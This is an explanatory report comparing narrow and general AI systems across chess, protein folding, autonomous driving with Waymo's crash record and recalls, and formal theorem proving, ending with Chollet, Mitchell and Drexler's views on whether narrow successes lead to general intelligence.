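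Language models can explain chess fluently but play much worse than chess engines, which give no explanations. Bhaskar and colleagues tried to combine the two in QUEEN, a model with about 4 billion parameters. It joins a Leela network with 240 million parameters, which plays at a near-superhuman level without search, to SmolLM3, a small general language model with almost no training in chess. Extra layers, which the researchers call a bridge, let SmolLM3 use Leela's activations as it generates text.

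The first stage of training taught the bridge to read those activations. The researchers froze both networks and trained only the bridge and some new symbols for pieces and squares, using questions that a program could answer exactly. The first questions were about what stands on a given square, and later ones were about which moves are legal. The hardest were the same questions about the position after up to eight further moves. The model answered 96% of new questions of this kind correctly.

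Next, the researchers paid $652 for GPT-5.6 Sol to write explanations of 15,000 positions, kept the 8,602 that recommended a sound move, and trained the model on them. After this training, its rating was 1782.

The model then learned from its own analysis over seven rounds, rather as AlphaZero's network learned from its search:

1. The model analyses a position and names three promising moves. If all three are mistakes, Stockfish's choice replaces the worst.
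2. It analyses the three positions that follow.
3. Another language model merges the three analyses into one explanation of the original position, without adding anything new.
4. Stockfish checks whether the merged line is better than the model's first idea. If it is, the explanation becomes training data.

QUEEN's final rating was 2697, more than 600 points above GPT-5.6 Sol's 2071 and close to 2730, the median rating of grandmasters in fast games on Lichess. The rating is based on 32 games against engines, so it is precise enough only to suggest that QUEEN is about as strong as a grandmaster online.

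The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which ones the rating depended on. They did this only at the first stage because the seven rounds are expensive.

| Version | Rating | Sound first move in puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, complete | 1782 | 73.9% |
| First stage, without Leela | Lost every game | 9.7% |
| First stage, without the questions about the board | Lost every game | 1.3% |
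| After seven more rounds | 2697 | 91.6% |

The version without Leela was trained on the same questions and received the same information about the position, as a plain list of where every piece stood, but it lacked a network that could already evaluate positions. The version trained without the questions had access to Leela's chess knowledge but couldn't use it. Further rounds of training might have fixed either version, but at this stage nearly all of QUEEN's chess ability came from Leela.

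The model did not need GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations. With explanations that a program filled in from templates, using Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation, it started at 2115 and was still ahead three rounds later, at 2497 against 2346.

Putting chess into words seems to reduce playing strength, since QUEEN plays worse than the Leela network it contains. It does not simply copy Leela, though, and chose a different move in 54% of 1,000 positions that had at least five nearly equal moves. This is weaker evidence of independent judgement than it may look, because a different choice does little harm in such positions.

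QUEEN's explanations are also worse than its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, gave them 2.76 out of 5 for using chess concepts correctly, compared with 3.61 for its own. The score it gave itself may be too high, but QUEEN's explanations do contain errors. In one sample, QUEEN recommended a sensible move but wrote that a knight on f8 was still on its starting square, although no knight starts there.

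### Calling an engine and writing one

In a common arrangement between playing unaided and calling an engine, the model proposes moves and a program checks them. Tang tried this with RedPajama, a general language model with 3 billion parameters and no chess training. One check rejected illegal moves, and the other used Stockfish to reject moves that did not improve the position. After each rejection, the model got a list of legal moves and tried again, up to ten times.

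The share of legal moves rose from 19% to 95%, and the share of correct moves rose from 1.2% to 21.2%. Tang presents this as a cheaper and more flexible alternative to chess training, which is fair for legal moves. The rise in correct moves is almost no evidence of the model's own ability, because Stockfish checked each guess and the model could try again after a rejection. A program that tried ten different moves at random from a list of 35 would find the single correct one about 29% of the time.

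If a model is allowed to get its moves from Stockfish, a chess test measures only whether it can operate the program. That is a real skill, and using Stockfish is sensible for anyone who wants good moves, but the narrow system is still the one choosing them.

Writing an engine demands more of the model, which must understand search and evaluation and produce working code. Language models have already written programs that play poker and StarCraft. DuelLab, a board game benchmark, also uses code generation and matches, and scores the results within each game's own pool. Chess should be one of the easier games for this because alpha-beta search takes little code and Stockfish's source is public. For the same reasons, it would be hard to credit a strong engine entirely to the language model that wrote it.

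### Asking a language model for a protein's shape

General language models do worse at protein folding than at chess. In *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked them to write the coordinates of one carbon atom for each amino acid in 334 proteins. They scored the answers with the TM-score, which compares the overall shape of two structures. A perfect match scores 100, two proteins with the same general fold usually score above 50, and unrelated proteins typically score below 20.

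Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged only 4.6, partly because incomplete answers counted against it. The researchers also tested four other general models. The version of Qwen they trained on protein structures beat the best of these on every measure, but its TM-score was only 16.9, about what a wrong structure would get. The comparison also favours the trained version, because a separate component converted its activations into coordinates, while the other models had to write coordinates as text.

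Many people have written about chess, so a general language model's strong move can come from something it has read about a similar position. Nobody writes out atomic coordinates in prose, and the coordinates must also be consistent, with hundreds of atoms at the right distances from one another. AlphaFold has a pair table and a structure module for this, which a general language model lacks. The language model could instead run AlphaFold, just as it could run a chess engine.

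### Can narrow training improve a general model?

Liu, Shi and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether learning about protein folding would help the language model Qwen with other tasks. In their method, Fold2Reason, a program generates 12 questions with exact answers for each of 1,000 proteins with known structures, such as whether amino acids 23 and 147 touch, or which of two distances is greater. Qwen learns to answer them from the protein's sequence, sometimes with related sequences as well. A second training signal rewards activations from which a separate component can recover the protein's geometry.

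The researchers kept Qwen's original parameters fixed and trained a small set of additional ones. They then removed everything else specific to proteins and tested the model on ten benchmarks covering spatial puzzles, graphs, science questions and general reasoning, with 76,725 questions in all. The average score rose from 45.09% to 48.33%, and scores improved on all ten benchmarks. Three separate training runs gave gains of 3.19, 3.12 and 3.40 percentage points.

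Training of almost any kind can change a model's scores, for instance by making it more likely to answer in the expected format. The researchers therefore trained three control versions, with the same number of steps and the same arrangement of questions:

| Training | Average score | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.09% | – |
| Real protein structures (Fold2Reason) | 48.33% | +3.23 |
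| Protein questions, with answers from one random hidden structure | 46.01% | +0.92 |
| Copying answers supplied in the prompt | 45.01% | −0.09 |
| Real questions, with answers belonging to other proteins | 44.82% | −0.27 |

Copying answers did not raise the average, so answer format can't account for most of the gain. The controls lacked the second, geometric signal, but this matters little because a version trained on the real questions alone gained 3.22 points. The random-structure control still produced more than a quarter of the gain, even though its answers, while consistent with one another, had nothing to do with the proteins in the prompt.

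Results on individual benchmarks were less consistent. On SciBench, a set of science problems, the control with answers from the wrong proteins gained 2.5 points, while Fold2Reason gained 1.0. Two controls also did better than Fold2Reason on LAB-Bench, which covers laboratory work. The largest gains were 6.8 points on hard questions about graphs and 6.1 on a test of spatial reasoning with images. Practice at working out which things touch and how far apart they are might plausibly help with both tasks.

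Smaller versions of Qwen gained more, with the 2-billion-parameter version improving by 5.4 points, while Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 gained essentially nothing. The gain grew with the number of proteins up to 2,000, where it reached 3.7 points, then fell to 3.0 with 4,000. Liu, Shi and colleagues leave open whether Qwen learned a reusable kind of reasoning, became more reliable at using what it already knew, or adapted to the form of the questions.

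SimpleFold trained on protein structures and learned only to predict how proteins fold. After training on a thousand such structures, Qwen improved slightly at graph puzzles, because it could already read and answer questions about graphs. The protein data added a little to a broad ability that Qwen had learned from other data.

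## Driving and mathematical proof

The goal of driving is almost as narrow as winning at chess, since a driver only has to reach an address without hitting anything or breaking the law. But the situations that can arise are unlimited, and a mattress, a flood or a police officer waving may turn up on any road. Mathematical proof, by contrast, has exact rules that a computer can use to check every step, but finding the steps may take ideas that nobody has had before.

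### How Waymo restricts the world

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Its cars are at Level 4 on the industry's automation scale, meaning they drive without human supervision under certain conditions. A Level 5 car would do so under all conditions, but none exists yet, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

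Engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain. It covers the places, kinds of road and weather that the company thinks its software can handle. Waymo maps each area in detail before it offers rides there, so the software already has the expected positions of lanes, kerbs and traffic lights and can focus on what moves or has changed. In California the domain is also a legal limit. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* refers to a November 2025 decision by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that extended the domain to San Diego, Sacramento and other areas.

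When the software cannot determine something, such as whether a road is closed, the car can also send a question to a remote worker. The worker looks at the camera views and answers it or suggests a path, but does not steer. Some of the general cognition behind the service therefore comes from its staff.

### General models inside the car

Since 2024 Waymo has published research on driving with Gemini, Google's general language model. In December 2025 it described a design in which two networks interpret the scene. One combines camera, radar and laser data for quick reactions. The other is a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images, which Waymo trained with the help of Gemini and then adapted to driving. In Waymo's example of a vehicle on fire ahead, the fast network may detect a physically clear lane, but the vision-language model recognises the fire as a reason to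 turn back. A third network uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path.

Using a general model for rare events such as a burning car makes sense, because driving datasets contain few of them but the internet has plenty of text and pictures about fires. It also makes driving a less pure example of narrow skill than chess, since part of the car's knowledge comes from a model that learned about much else. The car as a whole is still a narrow system because it can only drive. It is hard to tell from outside how much of its safety record depends on the general model.

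### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table gives approximate crash counts calculated from the company's percentages.

| Kind of crash | Expected at human crash rates | Waymo's cars | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
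| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

The figures include crashes that were someone else's fault. The gap was widest at intersections, where Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have been in about 404. It was smaller for front-to-rear collisions, where Waymo's cars were in 88 and human drivers would have been in 169, presumably because careful driving can't stop another driver from hitting the car from behind.

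Waymo counted its own crashes using the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The human rates come from police records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, with more weight on the areas where Waymo drives most. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raised the human rate for injury crashes to account for them. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

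IIHS separately compared Waymo's cars with human drivers, using crashes from 2021 to 2024 and about 50 million driverless miles. Its researchers reviewed each federal report and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers and had 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate. The study partly answers an earlier complaint that outsiders should do some of the analyses, a point that The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* conceded while defending the company's figures.

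Deaths are too rare to show yet whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New Republic for *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo would need to drive a billion miles before anyone knew. About 37,000 people a year die on US roads in some 3.2 trillion miles of driving. At that rate, average drivers would cause roughly three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven so far, so a difference between Waymo's count and three could easily be luck.

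The human benchmark also excludes freeways and does not account for snow, which is rare in Waymo's cities, or for differences between day and night. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) describes an industry with no common standard for judging safety claims.

Whether Waymo's cars count as superhuman depends mostly on the benchmark. They beat the average of all drivers, including drunk, sleepy and distracted ones, which is the right comparison for public safety but a much lower standard than beating the best human experts. A comparison with professional drivers would come closer to that standard, but Waymo says no public data are good enough to make one. The group Impact NYC claimed that Waymo's cars have a higher rate of serious crashes than New York's taxis and other for-hire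 cars. Miller, who writes a newsletter on transport, rejects the claim, which is hard to reconcile with a record of about three serious crashes in 271 million miles.

### Blackouts, floods and closed lanes

In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. But the software sometimes sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and so many cars did this at once that the requests backed up. Some cars waited in the road, and according to Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo promised to give the cars more information about regional outages. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During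 Crises* (2025), Koopman said that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

Remote assistance had worked as long as the cars' difficulties were independent of one another, but a blackout gives every car the same difficulty at once. Crowds leaving a fireworks display on 4 July 2026 had a similar effect. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of cars got stuck, some ran out of power, and one carrying passengers drove over a lit firework.

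Flooding repeatedly caused trouble for Waymo's cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that reached an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April. Waymo then recalled 3,791 vehicles because the software could slow down and then drive into standing water (NHTSA, 2026). In May Waymo paused service in Atlanta, Dallas and Houston because of flooding and severe weather (Tolomia, *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*, 2026). In November it also paused service in San Francisco after several cars got stuck on flooded streets in a storm (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

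The same pattern occurred with closed freeway lanes. According to a letter from NHTSA (2026), a June recall dealt with Waymo cars that could enter closed construction zones on freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November, when Waymo cars drove into an active work zone near San Francisco. Another car tried to pass police officers who were deliberately slowing traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November, and the company then withdrew from freeways everywhere, for the second time that year. It recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles and will keep them off freeways until it has a better remedy. None of the eleven incidents caused a collision or an injury.

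A second recall, filed the same day, followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed the officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. A human driver would assume the officer was still there.

Some of the failures involved common situations. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, but Waymo recalled its software in 2025 because its cars were driving past stopped buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) reports no resulting collisions. In November 2026 the regulator opened a new inquiry because most of the violations had happened after the fix. This is a little like KataGo, which learned to defend against the ring attacks it had practised and then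 lost to variations on them. A closed lane can be marked by cones, a lorry, flares or a policeman's hand signal, and software that recognises several of these may not have learned what they have in common.

The driving record suggests that a narrow system can work in an open world, and crash much less than average drivers do, if people first restrict where it operates. These restrictions can exclude places and road types but not events, and the blackout and the storms happened inside the approved area. Unlike a chess program, Waymo's cars can usually fall back on stopping, which probably explains why so many of these failures ended in traffic jams rather than injuries. Stopping is a poor response on a freeway, and when the software could not tell which lanes were closed, the company further restricted where the cars could drive.

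### Why exact rules do not close mathematics

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write a statement and its proof, so a small program can check every step. In principle, this makes proof a closed task. The input is a formal statement, the output is a proposed proof in Lean, and the checker accepts or rejects it.

The difficulty is in choosing the steps. A chess player has about 35 legal moves, but someone writing a proof may at any point introduce a new definition or an intermediate result (a lemma), and there are infinitely many of both. A well-known puzzle shows why this matters. Two diagonally opposite corner squares are removed from an 8 × 8 board, and the aim is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares. A program could try arrangements for a very long time, but a person can colour the squares alternately black and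 white, as on a chessboard. Every domino covers one square of each colour, but the missing corners had the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain, and no arrangement can work.

The puzzle can be stated without mentioning colour, so the solver has to come up with the idea of colouring. For this reason, McCarthy proposed it in 1964 as a hard test for theorem-proving programs. The proof checker doesn't help find the colouring, because it can verify a finished proof but can't measure progress on an unfinished one.

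### AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh et al., 2024) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which dealt with this difficulty in geometry. A deduction engine works out everything that follows from the points and lines already in a diagram, and a language model trained only on geometry suggests a new point or line whenever the engine can't complete the proof. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, the model might add the midpoint of the third side. This splits the triangle into two with matching sides, which lets the engine prove that the angles are equal.

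To produce training data, the researchers generated random diagrams, had the engine deduce what it could, and traced each result back to the points it needed. Some of these points appeared in the proof but not in the theorem's statement, so they served as examples of useful additions. About 9 million of the 100 million generated theorems needed such a point. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, a competition for the best school students, while the previous best program solved 10 and the average gold medallist about 26. Olympiad geometry is nearly a closed task, because a few kinds of construction are enough for most problems.

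AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, covers more of mathematics and works much like AlphaZero. The position is what remains to be proved in Lean, a move is a proof step, and the program wins when nothing remains. It trained on roughly 80 million formal statements, which another model had translated from about a million problems in ordinary language. For a hard problem, it also trained on many variations it generated before trying again.

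At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean. Some solutions took up to three days, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours. The programs solved neither of the two problems in combinatorics, a field whose problems often need an invention like the colouring of the board.

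### General models overtake them

A year later, two general models, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Gemini, each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, without Lean, so people no longer had to translate the questions. They also kept to the students' time limits. Both had some special preparation. Google, for instance, had given Gemini a collection of good solutions and some general advice on Olympiad problems. The problems also differed between the two years, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

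Olympiad problems still have known solutions that need only familiar tools. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's general language model, Claude. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the zeros of a particular function, apart from some that are easy to describe, all lie on one line. Their positions determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Many mathematicians considered the hypothesis the most important open problem in their field.

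The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). The proof also establishes the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed both results by computer, along with a 76,000-line version that appeared on 25 November. The second version is more than 200 times shorter, but the checker accepts both because it doesn't assess a proof's length or whether it helps anyone understand the subject.

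Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge, a professional mathematician, as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The result doesn't show that Claude could have found the proof alone. It also doesn't fit the arrangement in which a person has the ideas and a machine fills in the details, since Alpöge describes falling behind.

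Proof therefore shows that formal rules alone do not make a task suitable for narrow systems. Checking a proof is a completely closed task, and Lean's checker is as narrow as Stockfish. But finding a proof can require concepts from any area of mathematics, so a model trained on most of the mathematical literature has an advantage over one that can only make legal steps.

This doesn't prove that general cognition is necessary. People once inferred that chess required it because the best players they knew of were all general thinkers, and a specialised prover might yet learn to invent definitions. General models also get much of their mathematical skill from training on huge numbers of problems with checkable answers, which is similar to how AlphaProof learned. Perhaps Claude's knowledge of unrelated subjects such as contract law contributed nothing to its work on the Riemann hypothesis, and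 its breadth within mathematics was what mattered.

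## What separates closed tasks from open-world tasks

Driving is hard for narrow systems because almost anything can turn up on a road, and proving theorems is hard because a proof may need almost any idea. Chess has neither difficulty, and it also has so many other convenient features that we can't tell from chess alone which of them let a narrow program win. Tasks that lack one or two of these features are more informative.

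### Eight tasks compared

Seven features seem worth checking when deciding whether a task is closed. The system may see the complete state, meaning everything that affects the result. Its designers may be able to fix the set of actions in advance. It may have a simulator that takes little compute, plentiful data, and automatic scoring, which means that a computer can recognise success without a human judge. The cases it meets in use may resemble those it trained on. Success may also not depend on other people's conventions, such as the customs by which allies in Diplomacy decide who attacks and who supports.

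| Task | Complete state | Fixed actions | Cheap simulator | Automatic scoring | Plentiful data | Stable cases | Independent of conventions | What succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Search with a small network (Stockfish) |
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Self-play and search (AlphaGo Zero) |
| Poker, two players | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Near-equilibrium strategy and search (Libratus) |
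| StarCraft II | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Human games, then a league (AlphaStar), but not superhuman |
| Diplomacy | No | Orders only | Rules only | Yes | Some | No | No | Human-like planning and a language model (Cicero), at strong human level |
| Protein structure | Mostly | Yes | No | Yes | Some | Mostly | Yes | Specialised network (AlphaFold 2) |
| Driving | No | Yes | Approximate | Partly | For ordinary driving | No | No | Several networks, a restricted area and remote staff (Waymo) |
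| Proof | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Some | No | Yes | Narrow prover for olympiad problems (AlphaProof), general model for the Riemann hypothesis (Claude) |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. An amino acid sequence leaves out parts of a protein's surroundings, such as a zinc atom that helps hold it together. A program can simulate the rules of Diplomacy exactly, but not the players. Go's cases are only mostly stable because KataGo, which learned by playing itself, lost to ring-shaped attacks that rarely came up in those games.

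### What narrow systems managed without

Libratus beat four poker specialists without seeing their cards, so a narrow program doesn't need to know the complete state of the game. AlphaFold 2 had no simulator to check its predicted shapes, yet it beat every group of experts.

Unlimited data is not essential either. AlphaFold 2 learned from the measured structures of about 100,000 different proteins, while AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess. But there seems to be a minimum. Programs still predict RNA structures poorly, probably because laboratories have measured so few of them.

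A fixed set of actions helps make a task closed but is not enough. Driving is more open than StarCraft II, even though a driver does little except steer, accelerate and brake, while a StarCraft II player has about 10^26 choices at each step.

This leaves two candidates, a fully specified input and a measure of success available at scale. A fully specified input is a weaker requirement than a complete state. A poker player's input is the visible cards and the betting so far, and the rules define every possible input even though other cards are hidden. Chess, Go, poker, StarCraft II and protein structure have both properties, and narrow systems have at least matched very strong humans at all five. Stratego and Generals.io, which are not in the table, also have both, and programs have beaten their strongest players.

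A system's training score has to reflect the conditions in which the system will be used, even when the task is fully specified and a program can score any number of games. Diplomacy without messages is such a task, but DORA did badly among the stronger human-like players because its training score measured only success among copies of itself. KataGo's wins against itself likewise did not measure how well it defends rings of stones.

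Lean can check any number of attempts at an exactly stated theorem, yet a general model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis before any narrow prover did. This looks like another counterexample, but all the early attempts at a hard theorem fail, so a program learns nothing from them, whereas even a random game of Go has a winner. AlphaProof partly got around this by practising on variations of a hard problem.

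With these two qualifications, the two properties fit all eight tasks, but the fit is weaker evidence than it seems. It is easy to fit eight cases by adding qualifications afterwards, and companies probably chose several of these tasks because they expected machines to do well at them.

Chollet argues that aiming for a high score on one task works if the score captures exactly what people want from the system. In most robotics, the surroundings are too unpredictable for anyone to define such a score beforehand, so he thinks designers have to aim directly for flexibility. He quotes the researcher Friedberg's 1958 remark that people could get a machine to translate languages or run an organisation either by reducing the activity to an exact science or by building a machine that doesn't need exact instructions.

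### Images, language and unforeseen events

In one sense a photograph is fully specified too, because it is a grid of pixels with a limited number of possible values. The number of possible inputs is not what distinguishes it from chess. If each square of a chessboard can be empty or hold one of 12 kinds of piece, there are about 10^71 arrangements, most of them illegal. A black-and-white picture of only 28 by 28 pixels has about 10^236 possible versions.

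The designers of chess programs did the work of perception in advance by fixing what the input means. Each entry records which piece stands on which square, and nothing else can affect the game. A pixel, by contrast, records only how bright a point is, and that point could belong to a coffee mug, a puddle or a police officer's sleeve. Narrow systems can learn to interpret pixels themselves when the pictures come from a small, fixed world, as MuZero did with Atari games.

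General models still make mistakes with pictures from the wider world. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

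Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text. Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong, so models fail more often on this test than on easy questions in general. The 73% also depends partly on how many questions used pictures.

Other tests give similar results. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models on intuitive questions about images to perception, 41% to inferring something that the image doesn't show directly, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. *Lost in Perception* (2026) comes closer to showing a cause. It gave five models accurate descriptions of physics and geometry diagrams they had misread, and the models then solved a substantial share of the problems they had failed. The five did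 not include the leading commercial models.

The gap between models and people can be very large on particular tasks. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which includes tasks such as counting the separate regions of an image, the best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 problems (11%), while three people averaged 96%. Newer models may do better. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that eight models all failed the same 16% of its 2,876 questions in each of three runs, with counting the worst category. GPT-6 Astra, added later, ranked first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities tested but behind a rival in others, such as colour perception.

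Models are already ahead of people in some kinds of visual judgement. *FlowBench* (2026) tests predictions of how the objects in a scene would relate to one another after something moves. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 85.6% of questions about whether objects were near each other, compared with 71.3% for people. People erred mainly because they failed to update the scene in their heads. The comparison is rough because the people and the models answered different sets of questions.

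Language is as open as images, because a sentence can be about anything. It also used to lack a measure of success at scale, since a computer could not easily judge whether an answer was good. In their initial training, general language models are instead scored on how well they predict the next word of a text, which a computer can check without judging whether an answer is good. Text covers nearly every subject, so training on this one score produced a broad system. A measure of success at scale therefore leads to a narrow system only when the inputs are also narrow.

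Unforeseen events are harder to deal with because they can change the goal as well as the input. When a street floods, a car has to abandon its route and perhaps its destination. Nothing that happens on a chessboard changes the goal of checkmate. Chollet cites research in which 30 million recorded driving situations were not enough to teach a network to drive by plain supervised learning. More recordings of the same kind would probably contain few unforeseen events.

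### Skill bought with data or built-in knowledge

To show how designers can produce skill without intelligence, Chollet describes a program that stores examples in a table and responds to each new case by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited examples, it could master any video game, because every situation would have a close match. Adding examples makes the program more skilful, but no better at handling unfamiliar situations.

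Chollet's best example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play in the team battle game Dota 2 and beat top human players. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, non-champion players had found strategies that reliably beat it. The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on 15 billion positions also supports his argument, since it drops to near amateur level when the back-row pieces start in shuffled order.

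No real chess program could work like a table of stored examples. There are about 6.3 × 10^16 ways to play the first 12 half-moves of a game, so even 15 billion positions are a tiny sample, and a network that plays well must have learned regularities that hold for new positions. Leela's network looks ahead by following how the pieces move, which a table does not do. In 2019 Chollet compared the deep-learning systems of the time to such a table, though he allowed that later methods might generalise better. The comparison is hard to reconcile with a model that helped find a new proof.

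Chollet's broader conclusion also depends on his definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, accepts that efficiency in acquiring skills is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we ordinarily mean by the word. Someone could agree with Chollet about how AlphaZero got its skill and still call AlphaZero a little bit intelligent, as McDermott did with Deep Blue.

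### Is narrow success a first step?

Chollet's argument does not settle whether narrow successes bring general AI any closer. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, denies that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the belief that they do the "first-step fallacy", and his brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards the moon.

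Mitchell considers common sense the main obstacle. It includes infants' basic understanding of space, time, causes and other people, and the ability to apply that understanding to new situations. Adults use common sense without noticing, so they underestimate how hard it is to build. DeepMind's researchers called Go one of the most challenging domains, but Marcus pointed out that charades, though easy for people, is much harder for a machine because it requires acting, language and a sense of what others are thinking.

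Mitchell also argues that the words used to describe programs can make them sound more like general minds than they are. In 1976 McDermott coined the term "wishful mnemonics" for naming parts of a program with words like UNDERSTAND, and suggested G0034 as a less misleading name. Mitchell finds the same habit in DeepMind's remark that AlphaGo, a program that scores Go positions, "thought" it would win.

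The record of narrow systems supports Mitchell's argument. Stockfish still cannot play draughts after 18 years of improvement, and SimpleFold gained no second ability when its developers made it 30 times larger. Driving also turned out to be harder than forecasters expected. In 2016 *Business Insider* predicted 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020, but Waymo's fleet was 4,488 vehicles in November 2026.

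Her view is weaker when applied to methods. AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's method of learning board games to mathematics, and the transformer design works for language, chess and proteins. Mitchell's examples of the fallacy include a description of GPT-3, an early general language model, as a step toward general intelligence. That description looks better now than it did in 2021, because GPT-3's successors write software and solve research problems. She could fairly reply that GPT-3 was never narrow in the way that Deep Blue was. But she also listed conversation among the hardest things for machines, and general language models now converse fluently. Perception and movement have held up better as examples of tasks that are hard for machines.

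### General ability without a general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler accepts that individual AI systems may stay narrow but argues that this need not limit what AI can do as a whole. He pictures all possible tasks as a floor and each AI service as a tile that covers part of it. A coordinating program sends each task to a service that can do it, and if none can, another service builds one. Drexler argues that a large enough collection would amount to general AI, with superhuman services but no single agent pursuing its own goals.

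He also distinguishes narrow tasks from narrow knowledge. Translation only turns one text into another, but doing it perfectly would require knowledge of chemistry, sport, history and human motives. Google had already trained one network to translate 12 pairs of languages nearly as well as separate networks for each pair. A system could therefore have broad knowledge of the world and still only translate. Waymo's cars are a partial example, because they only drive, but one of their networks learned about burning vehicles with the help of a general model.

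Much of what people have built since 2019 resembles Drexler's picture, in which many narrow systems together cover a wide range of tasks. AlphaGeometry pairs a language model with a deduction engine. A language model gets a stronger chess move by running Stockfish than by choosing one itself. Language models given an hour have also written programs that play StarCraft, in effect building a new narrow system on request.

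Drexler's account is least convincing on coordination. In most of these combinations, a general language model chooses the tool or writes the new program, so the general cognition may have moved into the coordinator. Drexler also expected diminishing returns from stretching one system across all human knowledge, and doubted that the attempt would even be meaningful, but general language models do something close to it. He could reply that large networks sometimes divide the work internally. In one translation system he describes, thousands of small "expert" networks came to specialise in different features of the text without anyone assigning them. If so, whether something counts as one general system or many narrow ones may depend on where an observer draws the boundary.

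### Do open-world tasks reward general cognition?

Critics argue that the most valuable open-world tasks cannot be divided into services in advance. For example, much of the work of running a business with very little supervision would be deciding which jobs need doing, and a collection of services can't do that unless one of them understands how the whole business fits together.

The Riemann hypothesis is the best evidence for this, because Claude is a general model and no specialised prover had come close to settling it. Waymo's reliance on remote staff is also evidence, since they supply judgement that its software lacks. In both cases, though, the critics have to show that breadth made the difference, and Claude may have needed only breadth within mathematics.

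General models' errors with pictures are also a problem for the critics. These models contain far more information about the world than Stockfish does, yet some still cannot reliably count the mugs in a picture. Broad knowledge evidently does not provide every open-world ability, although the models may have that knowledge without the kind of general cognition that people have.

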